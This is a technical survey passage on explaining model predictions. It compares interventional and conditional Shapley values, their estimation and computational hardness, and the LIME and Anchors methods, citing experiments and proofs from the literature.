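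How much $a - b$ means depends on where the model came from. If a programmer wrote the rule "approve if $x_1$ is 1", $a$ and $b$ are part of the rule. If the model is a neural network trained on this data, nothing in the data determined them, and they may depend on the random seed, as Hase and colleagues warn. One training run might give $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, which makes the interventional values about (0.43, 0.08). Another might give $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.6$, which makes them about (0.18, 0.33).

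### The case for interventional values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but approximated it with the interventional average because the conditional one was hard to compute. Aas, Jullum and Løland (*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, 2019) treated the difference between the two averages as an error and developed better estimates of the conditional distribution. In response, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, 2019) argued that the interventional average was the right quantity and that the attempts to improve on it had made SHAP worse.

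Their main example is the model $x_1$ on the data above. It ignores $x_2$, yet $x_2$ gets a conditional value of 1/4. This doesn't break Shapley's axiom about features that never change $v$, because learning $x_2$ changes the conditional average. Sundararajan and Najmi had made the same objection in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), and proposed a stricter axiom, Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the model's output.

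Janzing and colleagues also give a causal argument. They distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the values someone types into the program. Income and neighbourhood are related in the world, but typing a different income into the program doesn't change the neighbourhood field. The effect of fixing some inputs is therefore the average output when the others keep their usual joint distribution, which is the interventional value function. The argument needs no assumptions about causal relations in the world because it concerns only how inputs affect a program's output.

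This seems right as an account of what it means for an input to affect the output, but it doesn't show that the model's outputs for the resulting combinations are worth averaging. In the two-feature example, $a$ and $b$ are real effects of the inputs even if the random seed determined both.

### The case for conditional values

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues argue that two models that behave identically on real data should get the same explanation. Otherwise, a developer can hide what a model does. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the "sex" input changed. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. Its interventional value for sex fell to zero, but the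 conditional values of the two networks were similar.

The zero is correct in Janzing and colleagues' sense, since the network no longer responds to that input. But it does not show that the network treats men and women alike. The network's predictions had hardly changed, presumably because other inputs, such as "husband", reveal a person's sex.

A conditional value can mislead in the opposite direction, by giving credit to a feature the model does not use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used a health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, it received conditional credit even though the model had no access to it, and the other features received less. A conditional value for sex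 therefore shows that sex carries information about the model's output, but not whether the model uses it. Chen and colleagues consider this useful for detecting hidden bias, though they point out that looking at correlations would also find stand-ins for a sensitive feature.

Frye and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial data where they knew why each outlier was an outlier. In a normal point, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite number. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every point correctly, but interventional values failed to rank those five features highest for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional values made this mistake far less often.

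The interventional method creates outliers of its own. Suppose a query keeps a few of the 15 consistent features and takes the rest from a random point. Half the time, that point has the opposite hidden number, and the result is a mixture of 0s and 1s. The forest seems to be correct to flag these mixtures, since they are abnormal, though Frye and colleagues describe this as uncontrolled model behaviour. The interventional average fails here because it compares the outlier with a background full of other outliers. So unrealistic queries can spoil an explanation even when the model's output on them is reasonable.

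They also show that, if a model predicts the true probability of each label, the conditional value function is $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the known features. To check this, they trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs. The average gain in accuracy from adding each drug matched its conditional importance in the original forest. The conditional values of an accurate model therefore show which features predict the label, but may show little about how that particular model works.

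### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on what the explanation is for. Someone refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model works, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about the model, so the explanation should be true to the data.

They tested the loan case with a logistic regression model that predicts default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their average, starting at the top. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. But this test favours interventional values by construction. In a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the interventional value is

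$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

which is exactly how much the output falls when feature $i$ is set to its mean. Logistic regression is linear in log-odds, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment illustrates what interventional values measure, but it isn't independent evidence that applicants should want them. Real applicants also can't change one feature and keep all the others fixed.

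For the biological case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they share credit within such groups. They then tried interventional values with Elastic Net, and these already shared the credit because the model spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. So part of the advantage of conditional values came from the use of Lasso.

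Others have looked for a middle way. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), Taufiq and colleagues keep the interventional average but discard every query outside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S; z_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr]$$

A classifier selects the inputs that belong to $\mathcal{Z}$, for example those where the data are dense enough. This prevents a developer from manipulating the explanation by changing the model's behaviour outside $\mathcal{Z}$. In the two-feature example, though, $\mathcal{Z}$ contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the method gives 1/4 to each feature for all four models, as conditional values do. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes another compromise, JBshap, and derives it from axioms about both the model and the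 data.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) brings the two kinds of value together by splitting the score into parts. Shapley's axiom about weighted sums shows how such a split can work. The conditional values are the interventional values plus the Shapley values of the difference $v_c - v_i$. For the model $x_1$ in the example, this gives

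$$\left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14\right) = \left(\tfrac12, 0\right) + \left(-\tfrac14, \tfrac14\right)$$

The model alone accounts for the attributions $(1/2, 0)$, and the correlation moves $1/4$ from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Reporting both parts seems better than choosing one, although the interventional part still depends on out-of-distribution queries.

In practice, the choice often depends on the software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular tool for models built from decision trees, compute interventional values by default.

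### Estimating conditional values

A researcher who wants conditional Shapley values has to estimate $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ for many subsets $S$. If $S$ contains two common features, the researcher can average the model's output over the matching rows of the dataset. With many features or continuous measurements, there may be no matching rows.

Frye and colleagues propose two methods. In the generative method, a neural network learns to fill in any set of missing features, and the model runs on the completed inputs. In the surrogate method, another network $g$ sees only the features in $S$, with a special value in place of the rest, and learns to predict the model's output on the full input. Training minimises the squared error

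$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\bigr]$$

and the best possible $g(x_S)$ is exactly the conditional average. The surrogate method has the advantage that the model under explanation only ever runs on real, complete inputs. The surrogate does see incomplete inputs, but it was trained on them.

They compared the methods using the same squared error, averaged over subsets (lower is better):

| Dataset | Interventional average | Generative method | Surrogate method | Best possible |
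|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

Even a perfect estimate of $v(S)$ predicts the model's output with some error, because the known features don't fully determine that output. The drug data have only ten yes/no features, so Frye and colleagues could compute this lowest possible error directly. Subtracting it leaves the mean squared error in $v(S)$: 0.0005 for the surrogate, 0.0100 for the generative method and 0.0198 for the interventional average. These correspond to typical errors in the predicted probability of about 0.02, 0.10 and 0.14. For the other datasets, we know that the surrogate is the best of the three, but not how close it is to the true conditional average. The surrogate also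 needed about a tenth as many model runs, though it has to be retrained for every new model.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) compares many more estimators and finds that assuming independence gives biased conditional values when features are dependent. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, includes the independence method for reference but advises against it.

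Olsen and Christensen extended the 2023 comparison with TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN can predict a column of a new table without further training, so they used it to predict the model's output from each subset of features. On the Abalone dataset, where the physical measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, assuming that features are independent gave an error of 9.144. The best earlier method reached 1.180 in nearly 12 hours, and TabPFN reached 1.142 in about four minutes. The times are only roughly comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor.

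Simple methods can match TabPFN when they suit the model being explained. On a diabetes dataset, where that model was linear, ordinary linear regression had an error of 0.126 after two seconds, and TabPFN had 0.125 after more than ten minutes. TabPFN did worse on models built from decision trees, whose outputs jump from one value to another. Olsen and Christensen describe the shortfall as marginal, which is fair for their Adult dataset (0.029 against 0.026) but not for Wine. On Wine, random forests had an error of 0.071 and TabPFN's best was 0.129, not far below the 0.145 from assuming independence.

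### What exact computation costs

Suppose we know the data distribution exactly. The Shapley formula still has a term for each of $2^{n-1}$ subsets, so we ask whether we can compute it without evaluating every term.

For a linear model, the interventional value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. Conditional values are much harder to compute. Even for normally distributed features, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues takes time proportional to $n^3 2^n$, though the exponential part only has to be run once because it doesn't depend on the input to be explained.

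Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, found how much the difficulty depends on the distribution. When all features are independent, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. Their proof uses the fact that the weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the size of $S$. It is therefore enough to know $V_k$, the sum of $v(S)$ over all subsets of size $k$. For yes/no features, let $p_j$ be the probability that feature $j$ takes its observed value. Raise each $p_j$ to $(p_j + t)/(1 + t)$ for some positive number $t$, and write $\mathbb{E}_t[f]$ for the new average output. Then

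$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} t^k V_k = (1+t)^n\, \mathbb{E}_t[f]$$

Each choice of $t$ gives one linear equation, so $n+1$ choices are enough to solve for $V_0, \ldots, V_n$. Solving this small system once with the feature of interest set to 1 and once with it set to 0 gives that feature's Shapley value without computing the exponential sum.

Shapley values are therefore easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees with independent features. For logistic regression, they are #P-hard to compute, because the model's average predicted probability is #P-hard to compute even if every combination of yes/no features is equally likely.

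Dependence between features can make conditional Shapley values hard to compute even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that just outputs one feature, $f(x) = x_0$, under a naive Bayes distribution, where the other features are independent of each other given $x_0$. The interventional values are easy to compute, since they are $x_0 - \mathbb{E}[X_0]$ for that feature and zero for the rest. But deciding whether a conditional value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

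Each $v_c(S)$ is easy to compute here, since it is the probability that $x_0 = 1$ given the features in $S$, which follows from Bayes' rule. The Shapley value is hard to compute because every subset gives a different probability, depending on the combined strength of its evidence. The proof uses this to encode the NP-complete problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

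Marzouk and colleagues compared the two value functions under three kinds of distribution. One kind has independent features. Another is the empirical distribution, which gives each row of a dataset equal probability. The most general is the hidden Markov model, which generates features one after another while moving between unobserved states, and can represent both of the others. For decision trees, they give these costs:

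| Distribution | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Empirical | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Hidden Markov model | Polynomial | #P-hard |

The same pattern holds for linear regression and for ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees. The result for empirical distributions is stronger than the table shows, because Van den Broeck and colleagues had already proved that conditional values are #P-hard for these distributions too. This is surprising, since one pass through the dataset gives the average output of any model. Interventional values are probably easier because the missing features always come from the same distribution, while conditional values need a different distribution for each subset.

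Interventional values lose this advantage for more complicated models. Even baseline values, which involve no averaging over replacements, are NP-hard to compute for tree ensembles that decide by majority vote. Baseline values are also hard to compute for the neural networks that Marzouk and colleagues study. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for networks with sigmoid units unless P equals coNP, and the problem is coNP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU units, which read their input one item at a time.

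Their proof for neural networks uses a voting problem. Suppose each member of a council has a number of votes and a proposal needs a fixed total to pass. A member with one vote matters only if some group of the others is exactly one vote short, and finding out whether such a group exists is hard. A small neural network can compute the council's decision, with each member as a feature. A member's Shapley value then shows whether that member's vote ever matters, so a fast way to compute Shapley values would also solve the voting problem quickly.

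### What the hardness results leave open

These theorems concern exact computation in the worst case. Marzouk and colleagues leave approximation to future work, but random sampling already gives a partial answer. One can estimate an interventional value by drawing a random order of the features and a random input from the data, then running the model just before and just after revealing feature $i$. As Sarpong and Commey note, averaging the difference between the two outputs over $M$ random orders gives an unbiased estimate whose variance falls in proportion to $1/M$. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, each difference lies between $-1$ and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 independent samples, or 20,000 runs of the model, then estimate the value to within 0.028 with 95% confidence, however many features there are and even when computing it exactly is #P-hard.

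Sampling is good enough to find the most important features, but it can't certify that a feature is irrelevant, because it can't tell a tiny value from zero. If one member of a 60-member council can change the outcome only by joining one particular group of 30 others, that member's Shapley value is below $10^{-18}$, and 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss that group. An algorithm that guaranteed a small percentage error would have to return zero for members who never matter and a positive number for everyone else, which would solve the hard voting problem of deciding whether a member ever matters.

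We can also learn little about any particular network from worst-case theorems. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on baseline and interventional Shapley values. Their algorithm starts with all feature subsets in one group and uses neural network verification to bound $v(S)$ over the group at once. It then splits the group by whether each subset contains a chosen feature, and keeps splitting until the bounds are tight enough. If the network behaves almost linearly within a group, the algorithm doesn't need to examine each subset individually.

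In tests on tabular data, enumerating all the subsets ran out of memory beyond $2^{20}$ subsets. The new algorithm found exact values with $2^{25}$ subsets in about five minutes. For a sonar dataset with $2^{60}$ subsets, it bounded every value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds. It computed exact baseline values for an image classifier with 64 patches in 34 seconds, because the classifier's output stayed constant over very large groups of subsets. But Boetius and colleagues found three datasets with fewer than 60 features where the algorithm couldn't produce tight bounds, so the number of features alone evidently doesn't determine the difficulty.

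Sampling works equally well for conditional values if the conditional averages are available. In the naive Bayes example, Bayes' rule gives each $v_c(S)$ directly, so 10,000 random orders would estimate the NP-hard quantity to within 0.028. With real data, the main obstacle is that the conditional distribution is unknown. If the estimate of $v_c(S)$ is off by at most $\eta$ for every subset, each Shapley value can be off by up to $2\eta$, and drawing more orders doesn't reduce this error. Users usually can't tell how large $\eta$ is. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, *shapr* and a similar package return conditional values without confidence intervals of established reliability. The 2026 paper provides such intervals for a feature's importance over a whole dataset, but not for the explanation of a single prediction.

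## LIME and Anchors: sampling near the input

The Shapley formula uses every subset of the features, including those that keep almost none of the input. Proximity sampling instead keeps the altered inputs close to the original, or gives more weight to the close ones. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* They reasoned that even a very complicated model may behave simply near a single input, much as a curve looks straight under magnification.

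### How LIME works

For a text with $d$ distinct words, LIME goes as follows:

1. Draw a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, each equally likely, and delete $s$ randomly chosen words wherever they occur.
2. Run the model on the remaining text.
3. Repeat this $n$ times (5,000 by default).
4. Give each sample a weight $\pi_i$ that falls as its distance from the original grows.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present.

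Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if sample $i$ still has word $j$ and 0 if not, and let $y_i$ be the model's output. The last step chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \,\bigl(y_i - \beta_0 - \beta_1 z_{i1} - \dots - \beta_d z_{id}\bigr)^2$$

and $\beta_j$ is the score of word $j$. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to a small number of words. For images, the features are patches of similar pixels, and LIME greys out the patches it removes. SHAP's software can estimate Shapley values with almost the same regression, using different weights.

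In one of their examples, a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of new posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

### Close to the input but unlike the data

An altered input can be close to the original and still be out-of-distribution. Take the dataset in which two yes/no features always agree, and a model with $f(0,0) = 0$ and $f(1,1) = 1$. Its outputs $a = f(1,0)$ and $b = f(0,1)$ are for inputs that never occur. If LIME explains $(1,1)$ and weights all four inputs equally, least squares gives

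$$\beta_1 = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

which is also the baseline Shapley value with $(0,0)$ as the reference. Now suppose we narrow the neighbourhood until $(0,0)$, which differs from the original in both features, has a negligible weight compared with the inputs that differ in one. The linear model then fits the other three inputs exactly, and $\beta_1 = 1 - b$. Narrowing the neighbourhood has discarded an input that makes up half of the data and kept the two that never occur.

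In practice, the samples aren't even very close. Since $s$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $d$, text LIME deletes about half of the words on average. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), who analyse the default software in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give the weight of a sample with a share $t$ of its words missing as

$$\psi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1 - \sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

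The width $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. (The software multiplies distances by 100, so its setting reads 25.) With half of the words missing, the weight is

$$\psi(0.5) = \exp\left(-\frac{0.293^2}{0.125}\right) \approx 0.50$$

A text missing half its words therefore counts half as much as the intact text. The weight is 0.98 with a tenth of the words missing and 0.02 with nine tenths missing. In the weighted average, samples of a long text are still missing about 30% of their words.

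Pham and colleagues found that their classifiers' accuracy fell on LIME's samples by 16.4 percentage points for film reviews, 25.7 for e-SNLI and 17.9 for MultiRC. Deleting a single word never lowered accuracy by more than 4.9 points. Part of the fall on LIME's samples must come from lost information.

LIME's version for tables changes even more of the input. According to Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the software divides the range of each feature into four bins, each with a quarter of the data. For every sample, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from that bin. On average, a sample therefore falls outside the original's bin for three quarters of its features. LIME draws each feature separately, so the samples don't preserve correlations in the data. The weights do little to offset the changed features. With the default width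 they report, $\sqrt{0.75d}$, a sample in which all $d$ features have left their bins still has a weight of $e^{-2/3} \approx 0.51$.

Explanations that rely on such recognisably artificial samples are also open to manipulation.

### Filling the gaps with BERT

Input marginalisation did not improve on plain deletion when removing single words, but LIME removes so many words that realistic replacements might help more. Pham and colleagues tested this by filling every gap in LIME's samples with BERT's most likely word. They did not average over several candidates because that would have taken too long.

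They then used the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) on film reviews. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained classifiers, so lower is better, and includes their results for plain deletion of single words:

| Highest-scoring words | Plain deletion | LIME | LIME with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% deleted | 74.59 | 75.51 | 73.99 |
| 20% deleted | 68.94 | 75.30 | 72.22 |
| 30% deleted | 67.89 | 77.45 | 70.82 |
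| 10% replaced using BERT | 76.79 | 78.14 | 74.13 |
| 20% replaced using BERT | 71.95 | 73.44 | 70.44 |
| 30% replaced using BERT | 67.62 | 70.57 | 70.48 |

BERT improved LIME in all six comparisons, although the last difference is tiny. It also improved LIME by just over three points at each level in a third version of the test, which took replacements from a BERT trained further on film reviews. But ordinary LIME did worse than plain deletion in every row, and LIME with BERT beat plain deletion in only three of the six. So on this test, BERT mostly offset the harm from removing many words at once.

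The known problems with retraining probably affected these results too. Accuracy for ordinary LIME went up when the share of deleted words rose from 20% to 30%, although deleting more words can't add information about the film.

The methods rank differently when scored by agreement with human highlights, an imperfect standard. Ordinary LIME had the highest F1 score (0.568), followed by LIME with BERT (0.557) and plain deletion (0.534). Extra training on film reviews did not improve BERT's result.

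BERT sometimes restores the original word, which may be one reason the benefit isn't larger. When this happens, LIME records the word as missing even though it is still in the classifier's input, and this pulls the word's score towards zero.

### How wide should the neighbourhood be?

LIME can also give distant samples less weight, but a narrower neighbourhood is not reliably better. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tested LIME with five widths. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, a text missing half its words has a weight of 0.15 at the narrowest width and 0.70 at the widest.

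| Width setting | Faithfulness, IMDB film reviews | Faithfulness, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 67.00 | 80.27 |
| 20 | 79.00 | 79.49 |
| 25 (default) | 74.00 | 77.94 |
| 30 | 69.00 | 80.27 |
| 35 | 70.00 | 80.56 |

On the film reviews, the best width was slightly below the default and the worst was the narrowest. On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech, the width made little difference, though the default was the worst of the five.

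Changing the width can change the sign of a score. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counts against the prediction when $\nu$ is about 0.1 and in favour of it when $\nu$ is above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a bad choice of width can make LIME give a score of zero to a feature the model uses. They study a simplified version of LIME for tabular data and the model $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$. With a width of 1, the two features get scores of about 11.4 and $-4.1$, although the model is equally sensitive to both. With a width of 0.53, the second score drops to zero while the first does not, so a user who saw only this explanation would conclude that the model ignores $x_2$.

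### What LIME converges to

LIME draws its samples at random, so its scores vary from run to run. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for any bounded model, the scores from the default software for tables settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. (The proof leaves out the software's small penalty on large coefficients.) If the width is very large, so that all samples have nearly equal weight, the limit is

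$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x) \mid x_j \text{ in the original's bin}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $p$ is the number of bins. With four bins, the score is 4/3 of the amount by which the average output rises when feature $j$ stays in its bin. Both averages are over LIME's own samples.

In this limit, a feature that the model never uses gets a score of zero. For a linear model, each score is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature. The scores for a sum of models are the sums of their separate scores, so one can analyse a random forest tree by tree. For models built from decision trees, however, Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts that can mislead a user.

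Mardaoui and Garreau obtained similar results for text. If a model only checks whether a particular word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and all the others 0. For a linear model that uses a standard word-frequency measure, a word's score is about 1.36 times its contribution to the output. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that LIME's scores for smooth models resemble sums of integrated gradients over each patch. Integrated gradients, another attribution method, adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the image being explained.

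These theorems establish what LIME estimates, but not that the quantity is worth knowing. If a neural network behaves arbitrarily on reviews with half their words missing, LIME will converge to an accurate summary of that arbitrary behaviour. LIME's linear model can also fit poorly near the input. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, even when the model being explained is linear, LIME's prediction for the original input generally differs from that model's, and more samples will not remove the gap. The gap arises because LIME only records whether a value stays in its bin.

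The proofs are also of little practical help in choosing the number of samples. For tables with ten features and outputs between $-1$ and 1, the theorem of Garreau and von Luxburg requires about $10^{20}$ samples to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. For text, the bound of Mardaoui and Garreau contains the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which is about $10^{69}$ at the default width. Both bounds must be extremely loose, since experiments with 5,000 samples matched the theoretical limits well.

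### A lower limit on the number of queries

Those bounds give a number of queries that is certainly enough. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, ask how many are necessary. They assume that exactly $k$ of the $d$ features matter and that the explainer has to identify them from outputs on masked inputs. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ possible answers, so identifying the right one takes

$$H = \log_2 \binom{d}{k}$$

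bits of information. If each query can supply at most $C$ bits, the explainer needs at least about $H/C$ queries. With a smaller budget, the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1 as the problem grows, however cleverly the explainer chooses its queries or analyses the outputs.

Suppose 5 of the 50 patches in an image matter. There are about 2.1 million possible sets of 5, so identifying the right one takes about 21 bits. If we divide the same image into 200 patches and 20 of them matter, identifying them takes about 90 bits. At 0.05 bits per query, the minimum rises from about 420 queries to about 1,800. A finer division of the image can therefore make an explanation less reliable if the number of queries stays the same.

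Karakaya and Ercetin also prove that the best possible decoder succeeds given enough queries. In their experiments, the regressions that LIME and SHAP use failed at some query counts where this decoder would have succeeded, so part of LIME's instability comes from its use of regression.

The theorem is hard to apply because nobody knows $C$ for a real network. To calculate it, Karakaya and Ercetin assume that the output is a linear function of the mask, plus random noise, and they treat the network's non-linearity as part of the noise. They say this gives a lower bound on the information per query. An impossibility result requires an upper bound, so explaining a real network might take fewer queries than they calculate. The theorem also applies only to finding all $k$ features exactly, while a user may be happy with most of them.

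### Anchors: rules that usually hold

A user can't tell from a LIME explanation which other inputs it applies to. "Not" counts in favour of a positive prediction in "this movie is not bad", but a user who expects the same in "not good" will be wrong. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore proposes explaining a prediction with an anchor, a set $A$ of features that nearly always preserves the prediction when the other features change. In the example, the anchor is the pair "not" and "bad".

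Let $D(\cdot \mid A)$ be a distribution of altered inputs that all keep the features in $A$. The precision of $A$ is the probability that such an input receives the same prediction as the original, and an anchor must satisfy

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\bigl[f(z) = f(x)\bigr] \ge \tau$$

Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau = 0.95$. They prefer the qualifying set with the greatest coverage, which is the probability that a random altered input contains the anchor.

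There are too many possible sets to test them all, so the search builds them up one feature at a time. It treats the choice between candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem, where the aim is to find the best option with as few samples as possible. To sample a candidate, it draws one altered input and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. It repeatedly samples from the candidate with the highest average precision so far and from the rival with the highest upper limit, and stops when the rival can't be better by more than 0.1. The search keeps the ten best candidates at each size and extends them by another feature. It returns the set with the greatest coverage among those whose lower confidence limit for precision exceeds 0.95.

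The anchor is guaranteed to have precision at least $\tau$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, where Ribeiro and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.05$. Checking a single set takes few samples. If we choose the set in advance and the prediction stays the same on all of 59 altered inputs, we can be 95% confident that the set's precision is at least 0.95, since $0.95^{59} < 0.05$. But the search is not guaranteed to find the smallest anchor or the one with the greatest coverage.

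### Ninety-five per cent of which inputs?

The guarantee only covers the distribution $D$ that the method samples from, which need not resemble the data. The lender in the earlier example approves anyone with an income who rents or owns a home. If half of the applicants rent and the other half own, and $D$ draws each feature separately, a quarter of the samples neither rent nor own. "Has an income" then has a precision of 0.75 and is not an anchor. If $D$ instead copies both housing features from the same real applicant, the precision is 1.

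The version of Anchors for tables keeps the anchor's features and takes the rest from a real row, as interventional Shapley values do. The resulting combinations can be unrealistic, but Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the anchors on real rows from three datasets, with three models each. The average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, and it fell below 95% in only two of the nine cases. For these datasets, the precision guarantee therefore held quite well on real data.

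We have less reason to expect this for text. The 2018 paper replaces words with similar words of the same grammatical type, which gives fairly coherent sentences, but *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) reports that the official software doesn't include this option. By default, the software replaces each word outside the anchor with the token UNK with probability 1/2. The 95% refers to copies of this one review with about half of the words other than "not" and "bad" replaced. But a user who reads that those two words virtually guarantee a positive prediction will naturally think of other reviews containing them.

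This choice also affects which words an anchor contains. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" whenever a review contains both "great" and "food", and a review has "great" once and "food" five times. If the anchor is just "great", the prediction changes only when all five occurrences of "food" disappear, which happens with probability 1/32. The precision is therefore 0.969, and the shortest anchor leaves out "food" even though the classifier requires it. Lopardo and colleagues prove that repeated words can be left out of the anchor in this way. They also prove that if Anchors checks every possible set of words, the anchor never includes words the classifier ignores, and for linear classifiers it contains the words with the largest positive coefficients, adjusted for how rare each word is.

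For images, the method pastes parts of another photograph around the anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that this is quite unrealistic, but still find it informative. Their network remained over 90% confident that it saw a beagle when the dog was underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body. An engineer may well want to know that the network doesn't need the features a person would consider essential. But tests on such images give little evidence of how often the anchor holds for ordinary photographs.

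A user who needs a guarantee that the anchor holds for every permitted replacement can add words to it. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) describes how to find the fewest extra words needed.

### How hard is it to find the smallest set?

An anchor is a probabilistic version of a sufficient reason. In the definition that Bassan and colleagues use, a set $S$ qualifies if

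$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr] \ge \tau$$

Setting $\tau = 1$ gives the strict definition, provided every possible input has nonzero probability under $D$. But if $D$ is the distribution of real applicants, "has an income" qualifies even with $\tau = 1$. The probabilistic definition can therefore avoid out-of-distribution inputs if we know the data distribution.

However, small sets become harder to find. Bassan and colleagues review earlier results, including a 2021 proof by Wäldchen and colleagues that the problem is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard for classifiers written as logical formulas. This class contains problems of deciding whether a suitable choice exists, where even checking one choice can require deciding whether most completions have some property. The hardness extends to neural networks and ensembles of decision trees.

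Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal probabilistic reason, which is one that contains no smaller reason. This holds even for a single decision tree with all inputs equally likely. A subset-minimal strict sufficient reason is easy to find on a decision tree by starting with all the features and dropping them one by one for as long as the remaining set still guarantees the prediction.

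Dropping features one by one can miss a smaller set that qualifies, because fixing more features may lower the probability. Suppose two independent features each take a whole number from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and a model outputs "yes" if both are 1 or neither is. To explain its "yes" for $(1,1)$, we start with both features fixed, which makes the probability of "yes" 1. With only one fixed, the other must also be 1, so the probability is 0.01. With neither fixed, it is 0.9802. If $\tau = 0.95$, the procedure can't drop either feature and returns both, although the empty set also qualifies.

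Bassan and colleagues found that this problem disappears if we ask for a global explanation, a single set of features for the model as a whole. Such a set must satisfy the condition on average over all inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Bigl[\Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr]\Bigr] \ge \tau$$

They prove that this average never falls when we add a feature to $S$. This is because, once we know $x_S$, the predictions for $x$ and $z$ are two independent draws from the same distribution over classes. If class $c$ has probability $p_c$, they match with probability $\sum_c p_c^2$. Since squaring is convex, learning another feature can't lower the expected value of this sum. In the example with numbers from 1 to 100, the average is 0.961 with no features, 0.980 with one and 1 with both.

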